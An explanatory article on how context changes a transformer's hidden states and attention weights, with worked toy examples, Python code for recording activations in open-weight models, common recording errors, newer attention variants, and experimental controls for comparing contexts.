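# Tracking hidden states and attention weights to study how context changes a transformer's computation

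## How context reaches the computation on each word

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Inside the network, each token has a vector called a hidden state, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. At most layers, the network also computes attention weights, which measure how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. Researchers can save both from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They can then compare either one for the same word in different contexts to find out what the context changed inside the model. For example, they can test whether the model processes "lamb" differently after "marinated" than after "friendly", or whether a remark early in a conversation still affects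 how it processes a name fifty lines later.

### From tokens to a prediction

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, give language models pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". Only the word before "lamb" differs, and it determines whether "lamb" means the meat or the animal. We assume that each word is one token, although a real tokenizer may well split "marinated".

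The model first looks up each token in a table of embeddings, which holds one learned vector for every item in the vocabulary. "Lamb" gets the same embedding in both sentences. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

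Two kinds of layer take turns. Attention layers fetch information from other positions. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on one position at a time: they multiply its vector by a matrix, pass each resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function, and multiply by a second matrix. With x for the vector at one position, a round of the two goes

x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors before it)

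x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and before each layer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector. Papers usually count one such round as a single layer of the model, so that "layer 20" means the twentieth round. The hidden state is the value of the stream at one position after one layer.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probabilities at "lamb" are for the token that comes next. The models discussed here are decoder-only, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and nothing after "lamb" can affect the hidden states at "lamb".

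### One attention head in numbers

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. A head has four learned matrices. Three of them turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

For a reading position i, the head then takes these steps, here with the scaling that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give:

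1. It scores every position j up to and including i: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the number of entries in a key.
2. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ), divided by the sum of the exponentials over all the positions it scored. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.
3. It mixes the values in those proportions: rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
4. The fourth matrix, the output projection, turns the mixture into a vector that fits the residual stream: W_O rᵢ.

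A toy attention head applied to the last three words, "the marinated lamb", has keys and values with two entries each. Its query at "lamb" is (1, 2).

| Position | Key | Value | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, −1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| marinated | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 | 2.12 | 8.34 | 0.73 |
| lamb | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.18 |

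Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.37, gives the weights 0.09, 0.73 and 0.18. The mixture of values is 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.18 × (1, 1) = (0.91, 0.27). Suppose the toy residual stream has three entries, and the output projection copies these two numbers into the first two and puts their sum in the third. The head then adds (0.91, 0.27, 1.18) to the stream. If the stream at "lamb" was (1, 0, 2), it becomes (1.91, 0.27, 3.18).

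The same head does this for every reading position. "Marinated" can read from itself and from "the". Because "the" comes first in this toy text, it can only read from itself, so it gives itself a weight of 1. The rows of weights for all positions make up the head's attention pattern for the text.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues divide an attention head into two separable parts. The query-key (QK) circuit contains the query and key matrices, which affect only the attention weights, and it determines where the head takes information from. The output-value (OV) circuit contains the value matrix and the output projection, which affect only the head's output given those weights, and it determines what information the head takes and how it adds that information to the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the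 field, still uses this division.

If we replace "marinated" with "friendly", and "friendly" has the same key but the value (0, 2), the weights stay the same, with 0.73 on the adjective. The mixture becomes (0.18, 1.73), the head adds (0.18, 1.73, 1.91), and the stream at "lamb" ends up at (1.18, 1.73, 3.91) instead of (1.91, 0.27, 3.18). Comparing only the hidden states of the two sentences would reveal this difference but not which earlier word produced it, and comparing only the attention weights would reveal no difference at all. The weights can also change without changing the head's output, if weight moves between two positions with equal values.

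Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the two parts separately. They imagine running the model once, saving every attention pattern, and then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In the simplified, attention-only models they study, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so all of the nonlinearity in the first run came from computing the attention patterns.

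In a model with more than one layer, the two parts affect each other across layers. The queries and keys of a second-layer head are computed from a residual stream that first-layer heads have already added to, so what one head copies can change which positions another attends to. The best-known case bears on in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour that comes from examples or information in the prompt while the model's weights stay the same. For example, a model given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will usually continue in French.

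Elhage and colleagues traced a simple way that context affects next-token prediction to attention heads they call induction heads. Suppose a text contains the surname "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "Durs" and "ley", and the model has just reached a second "Durs". In the first layer, a head that always attends to the previous token has copied the identity of "Durs" into the residual stream at the first "ley". In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the new "Durs", which matches the key at the earlier "ley" because that position now carries the information that "Durs" came before it. The head attends there and copies "ley", which raises the probability of "ley" as the next token. The mechanism works even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the ordinary statistics of language don't help. When the head finds no match, it attends to the first token of the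 text and contributes nothing, a pattern researchers call an attention sink.

Induction heads do not account for all in-context learning, and Elhage and colleagues worked out their mechanism in toy models with two attention layers, the fewest in which such heads develop. But they also report many induction heads in large models, and Rivière and Trott cite later work in which disabling these heads impaired in-context learning in models of several sizes. A head's attention pattern may not show why it attends to a particular token. The induction head's pattern shows that it attends to "ley", but the reason lies in another head, one layer down, whose own pattern looks unremarkable because it attends one token back.

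### The one route from earlier text

In a standard transformer, earlier text can change a later token's hidden state only through attention. The sum over j in step 3, together with the weights that go into it, is the only part of the computation that involves other positions. The embedding depends only on the token. Normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's own entries and divides by their spread (some newer models skip the subtraction). The MLP layer and the unembedding each take one vector and return one vector. Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case, a model with no layers, which embeds a token and unembeds it again. Such a model can learn at most which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

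Researchers make practical use of the difference between the embedding and the later states. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes decoders that learn to predict Llama-3.1-8B's vectors from recordings of a reader's brain activity. Context from the story can help a decoder predict a vector from layer 20 of 32, but not the layer-0 vector, which depends only on the word's identity.

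Context enters a word's computation only through attention, but it can do so without changing the attention weights. In the toy example, the weights stayed the same and the value changed. The value may already contain context, since the position it comes from has attended to earlier positions. MLP layers also produce some of the differences that a researcher finds. Once attention has brought in a trace of "marinated", each later MLP layer receives a different input and adds a different output, and MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The rule has a small exception in models that add a vector for the position number to the embedding, because a longer preceding text then changes a word's starting vector before any attention takes place. The rotary method, now popular, avoids this by applying position to the queries and keys and leaving the residual stream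 unchanged.

Hybrid models are a larger exception, because they replace many of their attention layers with layers that need less computation. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains that full attention computes a weighted sum of the value vectors in the preceding text, while linear attention summarises the history in a fixed-size recurrent state that every new token updates. A linear attention layer carries context forward, but it does not compute the softmax weights over earlier positions that a researcher would save from an ordinary head. In the open-weight Qwen3.5 family, three linear layers precede each full attention layer, and the largest model has 15 full attention layers out of 60 (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). The IBM Granite-4.0-H models that Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) examined in *Who Asks, Who Answers*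 have four out of 40.

Zeng and colleagues also tested what the linear layers contribute. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a small dictionary of eight pairs (cherry=steel, mango=wood and so on) and asked for the value of one key. Then they took the output of one block of three linear layers at the last position and inserted it into a second run with the same dictionary but a different question. In 99 of 100 prompt pairs, the model answered the first run's question, and the next full attention layer shifted its weight to the entry for that question. So the linear layers had built the query that the attention layer used to find the entry. Removing the same block cut that layer's attention to the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated. An attention record of a hybrid model can therefore show where its few full attention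 layers attended but miss much of the computation that determined it.

### Two records of one word

The hidden-state record for "lamb" in the two sentences has one vector per layer per sentence. Comparing these vectors shows whether changing the adjective altered the model's state at "lamb", from which layer on, and by how much. A common measure is cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and grows with the angle between them; for the two toy vectors above it is about 0.08. Rivière and Trott computed it for 504 sentence pairs in the Pythia models and compared it with people's ratings of how related the two uses of a word are. The distances explained 15 per cent of the variation in the ratings in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and 52 per cent in the model with 410 million. The vectors evidently reflect some of the difference in meaning, and those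 in the larger model reflect more of it.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tracked words such as "bank" and "bear" through the layers of three models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median distance between a word's hidden states in its two meanings was 0.48 in the early layers, 0.55 in the middle layers and 0.48 in the late layers, even though the predictions for the next word kept growing further apart. For control words, which kept their meaning while the order of the sentence changed ("The cat chased the mouse", "The mouse chased the cat"), the distances were 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19, so position and grammatical role alone do not account for the distances between meanings.

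But some of Scott and colleagues' sentence pairs are weaker evidence than they appear, because a word's hidden state in a decoder-only model can't reflect later words. One pair is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The words that settle the meaning of "bank" come after it in both sentences, so the distance between its two hidden states reflects only the difference between "The" and "I need to go to the". Pairs like "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief" don't have this problem. Scott and colleagues also swapped late-layer vectors between paired sentences, and about 95 per cent of the model's ten most likely next tokens then matched those of the sentence the vector came from. But one of their printed examples, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", is identical up to and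 including "bank", so a swap at that word would change nothing. The result must come from pairs that differ before the swapped word or from a swap at a later word.

The attention record for "lamb" is a row of weights for each head in each layer, showing which earlier positions the head read from and in what shares. In the smallest Pythia model, Rivière and Trott found a head in layer 3 that gave the disambiguating adjective an average weight of 0.76, far above what most heads gave it. This weight may have reflected the adjective's position rather than its meaning, because when they changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the head put most of its weight on "of", the word just before the noun. Another head in the same layer kept attending to the adjective, as did several heads in the larger model.

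The two heads in the small model contributed to the result. Rivière and Trott set their query and key matrices to zero, which disrupts the heads' attention patterns but leaves their value matrices and output projections unchanged. The model's distances then explained less of the human ratings, and the drop was about three percentage points larger than when they did the same to other heads in that layer. In the larger model, doing this to the six most consistent heads had an average effect across layers of only about a tenth of a percentage point, and no detectable effect in the layer that matched the ratings best.

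## Recording hidden states and attention patterns in open-weight models

Researchers can record hidden states and attention patterns during an ordinary run of the model. Suppose a researcher wants to know how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, processes a name in the last line of a conversation. The researcher has to put the conversation in the model's chat format, run the model once, and copy the hidden states and attention weights before the software discards them.

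### One recording from start to finish

A chat model reads a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. The chat template, a script that comes with the model, joins the messages into one text and puts markers around each message to show who wrote it and where it ends. It may also add its own text. Llama 3.1's template, for example, inserts a short system message with two dates.

The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. Next, the researcher finds the position of the name in the token sequence. If the name was split into several tokens, the last one is usually the best to study, because it is the only one of them that can attend to the whole name.

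Next, the model processes the sequence in one forward pass. It doesn't have to write an answer, because the same pass that predicts the next token also computes the hidden states and attention weights for all the existing ones. Most researchers load open-weight models with Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face. With it, the whole recording takes a few lines of Python:

```python
import torch
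from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, dtype=torch.bfloat16, attn_implementation="eager")

inputs = tok.apply_chat_template(
    messages, add_generation_prompt=True,
    return_dict=True, return_tensors="pt")

with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True,
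                output_attentions=True)

torch.save({"ids": inputs["input_ids"],
            "hidden": out.hidden_states,
            "attention": out.attentions}, "run1.pt")
```

Here `messages` holds the conversation. According to Hugging Face, `output_hidden_states` returns the embeddings and the output of each layer, and `output_attentions` returns the weights after the softmax, with one table per head in each layer. This model therefore has 33 arrays of hidden states and 32 arrays of attention weights. Entry 20 of the hidden states is the output of the twentieth layer, which is `layers[19]` inside the model because Python counts from 0.

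The last line saves the token numbers with the arrays, because without them nobody can check later which vector belongs to which word. Recording the library and chat template versions also helps, since both change.

### Hooks and the libraries built on them

The two `output_` options return everything or nothing. A hook is more selective. PyTorch, the software framework that Transformers runs on, lets a researcher attach a function to any part of a model, and it calls that function whenever the part finishes its computation. This hook saves the output of layer 20 and nothing else:

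```python
saved = {}

def keep(module, inputs, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved["layer 20"] = h.detach().cpu()

handle = model.model.layers[19].register_forward_hook(keep)
model(**inputs)
handle.remove()
```

A hook can also return a changed value, which the model then uses instead of the one it computed. Ablation, activation patching and steering all work this way.

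The line that checks for a tuple guards against a silent error. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that from version 4.54 of Transformers on, Llama and Qwen layers return their hidden states directly instead of as the first item of a tuple. Older code that takes the first item now gets only the hidden states of the first text in the batch. The code often still runs, but a later step meant to select the last token's vector may instead select the last entry of every token's vector. Dumas's library, nnterp, uses the same names for model parts across architectures. When it loads a model, it tests that arrays have the right shapes, that attention weights sum to 1, and that interventions change the output. Dumas describes these tests as sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs can get past them.

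TransformerLens, an older and widely used library, attaches hooks throughout the model and collects their values with one command, `run_with_cache`. Attention weights in the first layer, for example, are under `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`. Researchers can also record a single value to save a lot of memory, as TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes. Until version 3, the library reimplemented every architecture it supported, so new models arrived late and any deviation from the original could cause bugs. Version 3, which Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0*, uses Hugging Face's implementation through an adapter. At its release in April, it had adapters for 48 architectures but did not yet have the old option for spreading a model over several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models for many users.

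NNsight, presented in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), lets researchers write an experiment as ordinary PyTorch code in a block that runs along with the model. In one example, three lines of code set three neurons in an MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B to 10, and the model then completes "The truth is the" with a word like "lie". Adding `remote=True` sends the same experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large models loaded and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1 TB of GPU memory, far more than most academic groups have. NDIF offers free access to DeepSeek-R1 models and several sizes of Llama 3.1, and its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the 405-billion-parameter Llama among them.

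The inference engine vLLM is faster than any of these for extracting hidden states from thousands of texts. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* describes a mode that writes the hidden states of chosen layers to disk along with the token IDs. This mode doesn't save attention weights.

### Why fast attention code returns no weights

The first script above sets `attn_implementation="eager"`. Eager attention runs the steps of an attention head one at a time and stores the complete table of attention weights between steps. By default, Transformers uses a faster method called SDPA (scaled dot-product attention), according to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*. SDPA and the related FlashAttention use fused kernels, GPU programs that combine several steps of a computation so that intermediate results don't have to be written to the GPU's main memory.

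For attention, the intermediate result is the table of weights itself. The toy head from the previous section shows how a kernel can do without it. At "lamb", the exponentials of the scores were 1.00 for "the", 8.34 for "marinated" and 2.03 for "lamb", and the values were (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A fused kernel works through the positions in blocks and keeps only two running totals:

1. After the block "the marinated", the sum of the exponentials is 9.34. The sum of the values, each multiplied by its exponential, is (8.34, 1.00).
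2. After the block "lamb", the totals are 11.37 and (10.37, 3.03).
3. The kernel divides the second total by the first and gets (0.91, 0.27).

This is the same mixture that the head produced before, but the kernel never computed the weight of 0.73 on "marinated", because it divided only once, at the end. Real kernels also subtract the largest score so far to keep the exponentials from growing too large, and rescale both totals when a larger score appears. Since the individual weights are never computed, a hook can't record them, and Dumas's library, like the others, has to switch to the slower eager code to read them.

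### How much storage a recording needs

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and its hidden states have 4,096 entries. At 16 bits, each number takes two bytes. For a text of T tokens, a full recording therefore needs

attention weights: 32 × 32 × T² × 2 = 2,048 T² bytes

hidden states: 33 × 4,096 × T × 2 = 270,336 T bytes

| Recording | 1,400 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, every layer and token | 0.38 GB | 35 GB |
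| Attention weights, every head and token | 4.0 GB | 35 TB |
| Attention weights, last token only | 0.003 GB | 0.27 GB |
| Keys, every layer and token | 0.09 GB | 8.6 GB |

A text of 1,400 tokens is a few pages long, and the model accepts at most 131,072 tokens. Almost half of each attention table is zeros, since no token can attend to a later one, but leaving them out only halves the total. Discarding the tables after each layer doesn't solve the problem either, because eager attention has to hold at least one layer's tables in memory while it computes them. For the longest input, one layer's tables take 1.1 TB, while a typical research GPU has 80 GB.

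Most questions about context concern one reading position, such as the last token or the name, and need only one row of each table. A researcher can run the model with a fast kernel and calculate those rows afterwards. The keys are already available, because the model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token, as Hugging Face's *Cache strategies* explains. The remaining work for each layer is short:

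1. Capture the query at the chosen position with a hook on the query projection, and apply the rotation that encodes its position. The cached keys already include theirs.
2. For each head, take the dot product of the query with the key at every position up to and including the chosen one, and divide by √128, since a key in this model has 128 entries.
3. Apply the softmax.
4. Mix the cached values with the resulting weights, and compare the mixture with the output that the fast kernel gave for that head. If they differ by more than rounding error, a step is missing.

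The fourth step matters because models differ in how they compute attention. Raschka notes in *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures* that Qwen3 normalises its queries and keys before comparing them. OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned sink score to the softmax. To record attention for only the last token, a researcher can run the earlier tokens with the fast kernel, keep the cache, and then feed in the final token with eager attention, which builds only one row of attention weights per head.

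### Recording errors that change the results

A bug that returns no values is annoying but harmless. SemanticDiff's *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* shows one in version 5 of the Transformers library, where the image-text model CLIP returned nothing in place of attention weights. Other bugs return plausible but incorrect numbers, so a measured difference between two contexts may come from the recording rather than the model.

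In Llama and most similar models, the Transformers library applies the model's final normalisation to the last entry of `hidden_states` but not to the others. This step also multiplies each component of the vector by a learned factor, so it changes the vector's direction as well as its length. A plot of distances by layer can therefore jump at the end even if the last layer did nothing unusual. vLLM returns the last layer's output without this normalisation, so the two tools give different vectors under the same name. A hook on the last layer avoids the problem by recording its output before normalisation.

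The library may also have changed the model's weights. Older versions of TransformerLens did so by default when they loaded a model. Among other changes, they centred the weights that write to the residual stream, so that the entries of every hidden state average to zero. If the model's normalisation subtracts the average anyway, centring changes the hidden states but not the predictions. The two toy vectors for "lamb" in the previous section had a cosine distance of 0.08. Subtracting each vector's average from its entries raises the distance to 0.30. The effect is exaggerated because the vectors have only three entries, but distances from centred and uncentred models aren't comparable. TransformerLens 3 doesn't make these changes unless the user requests them, so a script can give different distances after an upgrade even though the model's answers stay the same.

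Loading can also cause less visible errors. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* documents one with Apple's OpenELM models. Version 5 of Transformers fills their causal mask with zeros, so the mask no longer stops tokens from attending to later ones. TransformerLens rebuilds the mask after loading. Researchers can test any model for this problem by changing the end of a text and checking that the earlier hidden states stay the same.

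Llama's tokenizer normally puts a special start token before the text, and heads in many layers use this first position as an attention sink. If the token is missing, the first ordinary word receives that attention instead, and its hidden state may look very unusual. With chat models, researchers often add the start token twice, because the template already contains it and the tokenizer's default settings add another when the formatted text is tokenized. Qwen's tokenizers don't add a start token, so the first token of the template or text becomes the attention sink. With any model, both contexts in a comparison need the same beginning.

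When a researcher runs several texts at once, the software pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens so that all have equal length, which can lead to recording the wrong hidden states. If the padding is on the right, code that takes "the last hidden state" of a short text gets the state of a dummy token. If the padding is on the left, the real tokens move to higher indices, so a position saved from the unpadded text now points to a different token. The model also needs an attention mask that excludes the dummy tokens, or they become part of the context. Running one text at a time is slower but avoids these problems.

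Some differences between recordings come from rounding. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits, so it stores an entry near 1,000 as a multiple of 4. The eager and SDPA versions of attention are mathematically equivalent, but they add numbers in a different order and round differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, a tiny difference can change which blocks the router picks, and the hidden states then diverge much further. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports an error with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the library's logits for one such model, Mixtral, in 16-bit precision. Researchers can measure the effect in their own set-up by recording the same text twice, for example with two attention implementations. If a difference between contexts is no larger than the difference between those two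 runs, it may be due to rounding alone.

Many studies record a model's hidden states after a conversation has ended, by feeding the finished text back to the model. In principle this gives the same hidden states as the original conversation, because each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. It also gives the hidden states for the last token, which the model never processes during generation. But the replayed tokens have to match the originals. If the model generated a word as two unusual pieces, the tokenizer may encode it as a single token in the replay. Templates for reasoning models often delete the model's earlier reasoning, so the replayed text lacks part of the original context. Saving the token IDs during generation and replaying those prevents both errors. Researchers who replay a conversation that the model did not write are studying how it processes someone else's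 words.

### What an attention pattern is in newer models

In the attention described so far, each head has its own queries, keys and values and can read from every earlier position. Few current models work exactly like this, because it needs a lot of memory and computation for long texts. Each of the common alternatives changes what a researcher can record.

Grouped-query attention changes the least. Several heads share one set of keys and values but keep their own queries. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values per layer, so four heads share each set, but each layer still has 32 attention patterns. In the recalculation described above, query heads 1 to 4 use the first set of keys, heads 5 to 8 use the second, and so on. An experiment that alters one set of keys or values affects four heads at once.

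Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short vector per token and expands them again when a head uses them. The attention weights keep their usual form, but the cache contains only the compressed vectors, so a researcher must expand these into keys before calculating even a single row of attention weights.

In a layer with sliding-window attention, a token can attend only to a fixed number of tokens just before it. If the window is 128 tokens, a word 300 tokens back gets a weight of exactly zero, however relevant it is. That zero comes from the layer's design and doesn't show how much weight the head would have given the word without the window. The word can still have an influence, because most such models also have layers with full attention, and tokens inside the window may carry information from further back. Comparisons between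 contexts of different lengths need particular care, because a longer context can push the word of interest out of the window.

Sparse attention also limits which positions a token can attend to, but the model selects those positions itself. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in the open-weight model MiniMax-M3. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. For each token and each group of heads, a small index branch scores every earlier token, rates each block by its highest-scoring token, and selects 16 blocks, always including the current one. The heads then apply ordinary attention to at most 2,048 tokens, about 0.2 per cent of a million-token text. In a 1,400-token text, the index branch selects every block, so the result is the same as full attention.

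For longer texts, a recording of a sparse layer should therefore include both the blocks the index branch selected and how each head divided its weight among the tokens in those blocks. A change in context can affect either one. If a block drops out of the selection, the weights on its tokens fall to zero and the weights on the remaining tokens rise, even though the remaining tokens' scores haven't changed. The index branch's scores can't replace the attention weights, because Lai and colleagues trained them to match the average attention of the heads in a group, so they can't show what a single head does.

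Linear attention has no softmax weights, but a researcher can still work out how much each earlier token contributes. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, give a simple version of such a layer. At every token t, it updates its state, a table of numbers S:

Sₜ = Diag(aₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜᵀ,  oₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

The vector aₜ has entries between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the old state survives, and oₜ is the output (before a gate that can scale it down). Writing out the updates one after another gives

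oₜ = Σⱼ cₜⱼ vⱼ,  with cₜⱼ = qₜ · (aₜ ⊙ … ⊙ aⱼ₊₁ ⊙ kⱼ)

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The coefficients c play the part of attention weights. With the toy keys from before, the query (1, 2), and a state that loses half its content at every step, they are 0 for "the", 1.5 for "marinated" and 1 for "lamb". They don't sum to 1, and they can be negative. Recent models use more complicated updates that also erase part of the state before writing to it, so the contribution of one token then depends on the tokens that came after it. A researcher can compute these coefficients, but they don't belong on the same scale as the softmax weights from another layer.

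### Which models use what, and which ones researchers study

The leading open-weight models of late 2026 mostly combine several of these methods. Rizwan and colleagues describe Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as having 69 linear-attention layers and 24 layers of gated latent attention, in which a gate can reduce a head's output to nearly zero. Lai and colleagues list recent Qwen models as mixing in linear attention, OpenAI's open-weight models and a 2026 MiMo model from Xiaomi as using sliding windows, and DeepSeek's recent models as using sparse attention. The last column shows whether TransformerLens listed an adapter for each model in May 2026.

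| Models | Attention | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Qwen3 | Full, with grouped queries | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Latent | Yes |
| gpt-oss, Gemma 3, OLMo 3 | Sliding windows in some layers, full in others | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 | Linear in three of four layers, full in the fourth | Yes, for text-only models without experts |
| MiMo (2026) | Sliding windows in some layers | No |
| DeepSeek (2026) | Sparse | No |
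| MiniMax-M3 | Sparse, with grouped queries | No |
| Kimi K3 | Linear in 69 layers, gated latent in 24 | No |

The list also lacks an adapter for the GLM models. The developers have since added more adapters, and the copy of the project's repository on GitCode includes ones for MiniMax-M2 and for mixture-of-experts Qwen3.5 models, although nobody had yet verified the 35-billion-parameter versions. Even with an adapter, the record may be incomplete. Larson calls the support for hybrid models a rough proof of concept, and Dumas lists attention weights for gpt-oss as work in progress in nnterp.

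If a model without an adapter runs in PyTorch, researchers can still use ordinary hooks or wrap it with NNsight, but they have to read its code to find out what each part returns. This is necessary even for hidden states in Kimi K3. Rizwan and colleagues report that the model replaces the running sum of the residual stream with a learned weighting of the outputs of earlier layers, so "the residual stream after layer 20" has no exact equivalent. A hook can record what layer 21 receives, but that is a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, not their plain sum.

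These difficulties have affected few published results because most researchers work with smaller and older models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and compared the scores of the largest open-weight model in each on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent, although much better open-weight models were available. The survey ended in 2024, but the pattern continues in newer work. Rivière and Trott used Pythia models from 2023, and Scott and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B, from 2024. These models all use full attention in every layer, so their attention patterns cover every earlier token, which is no longer true of many layers in the newest models.

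## Comparing hidden states with and without a context

Suppose a researcher asks an open-weight model "What is the capital of Australia?" twice, once alone and once after a 1,000-token article on the history of Sydney. The article never names the capital. The question has the same tokens in both runs, so the researcher can compare each token's hidden states layer by layer. These will differ, because in a full-attention layer each token of the question attends at least a little to the article. It is harder to find out which property of the article produced the difference.

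### Controls for length, wording and position

Any long text placed before the question changes the hidden states, whatever its subject. It moves the question further from the start token, and since attention weights sum to 1, it leaves less weight for the question's own tokens. To separate these effects from those of the article's content, the researcher can replace the article with other texts of the same length.

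| Text before the question | Shared with the Sydney article | What a difference from the Sydney run suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Article on baking bread | Length, ordinary English | The subject matters |
| Sydney article with its words shuffled | Length, vocabulary | Word order matters, and with it the meaning of the sentences |
| Paraphrase of the Sydney article | Length, facts | The exact wording matters |

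If the paraphrase changes the hidden states as much as the bread article does, the researcher has measured an effect of wording rather than of facts about Sydney.

Suppose that at the question mark in layer 20, the cosine distance from the question-alone run is 0.30 for the Sydney run and 0.28 for the bread run. The 0.02 difference could understate the effect of the article's subject, because the two articles may have moved the hidden state about equally far in different directions. The distance between the Sydney and bread runs measures that effect more directly, and distances among runs with several unrelated articles show how large that distance would be by chance.

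Equal length also keeps the question's tokens at the same positions. The researcher should check the token IDs where the passage meets the question, because a tokenizer may merge the end of the passage and the start of the question into one token.

A copy of the model with random weights tests whether the architecture alone could produce the result. `AutoModelForCausalLM.from_config` in the Transformers library builds one. Its attention heads are untrained, but they still mix information from the article into the hidden states of the question's tokens. If the distance between hidden states in different contexts also grows from layer to layer in this copy, the growth in the trained model is not evidence of learned processing. Only the pattern across layers can be compared between the two models, because the size of the differences depends on how large the random weights are.

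Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with Gemma-2-27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. They placed 36 common words on a six-by-six grid and gave the model a random walk over it, so each word in the text was a neighbour of the one before. They then added a new five-word walk on the same grid, either within the first 64 tokens or near the end of a context of up to 1,024 tokens. They used the angle between successive steps to measure how straight a path the hidden states took from word to word. In layers 15 to 25, the path was 0.75 standard deviations straighter after a long context than after a short one.

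Another experiment tested whether the model was just copying. When the test walk had already appeared once, early in the long context, the path was no straighter than without the repetition. In a separate test on 600 story passages, shuffling the tokens greatly reduced the straightening.

The grid comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grid, though, because the long context also differs from the short one in length, in the position of the test words, and in how often each word has already appeared (about 28 times on average in 1,024 tokens). A comparison with an equally long series of the same words in random order would have shown how much of the straightening depends on the grid.

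A researcher also needs many passages, because an odd phrase in a single article may affect the result. Each passage counts as one observation. Hosseini and colleagues tested straightness this way, using 200 walks per condition. For the model's predictions, however, they report a t statistic of 122 from 1,000 samples, which are evidently the five tokens from each of the 200 walks. Tokens from the same walk are not independent, so the statistic overstates how certain the effect is, though the effect is still large.

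### Cosine similarity and its dominant dimensions

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two hidden states u and v. It is zero when the context changes only the length of a hidden state. Euclidean distance, the length of u − v, also reflects changes in length.

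The dot product is a sum over dimensions, so one large entry can determine the result. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but removing the first dimension leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of 0.

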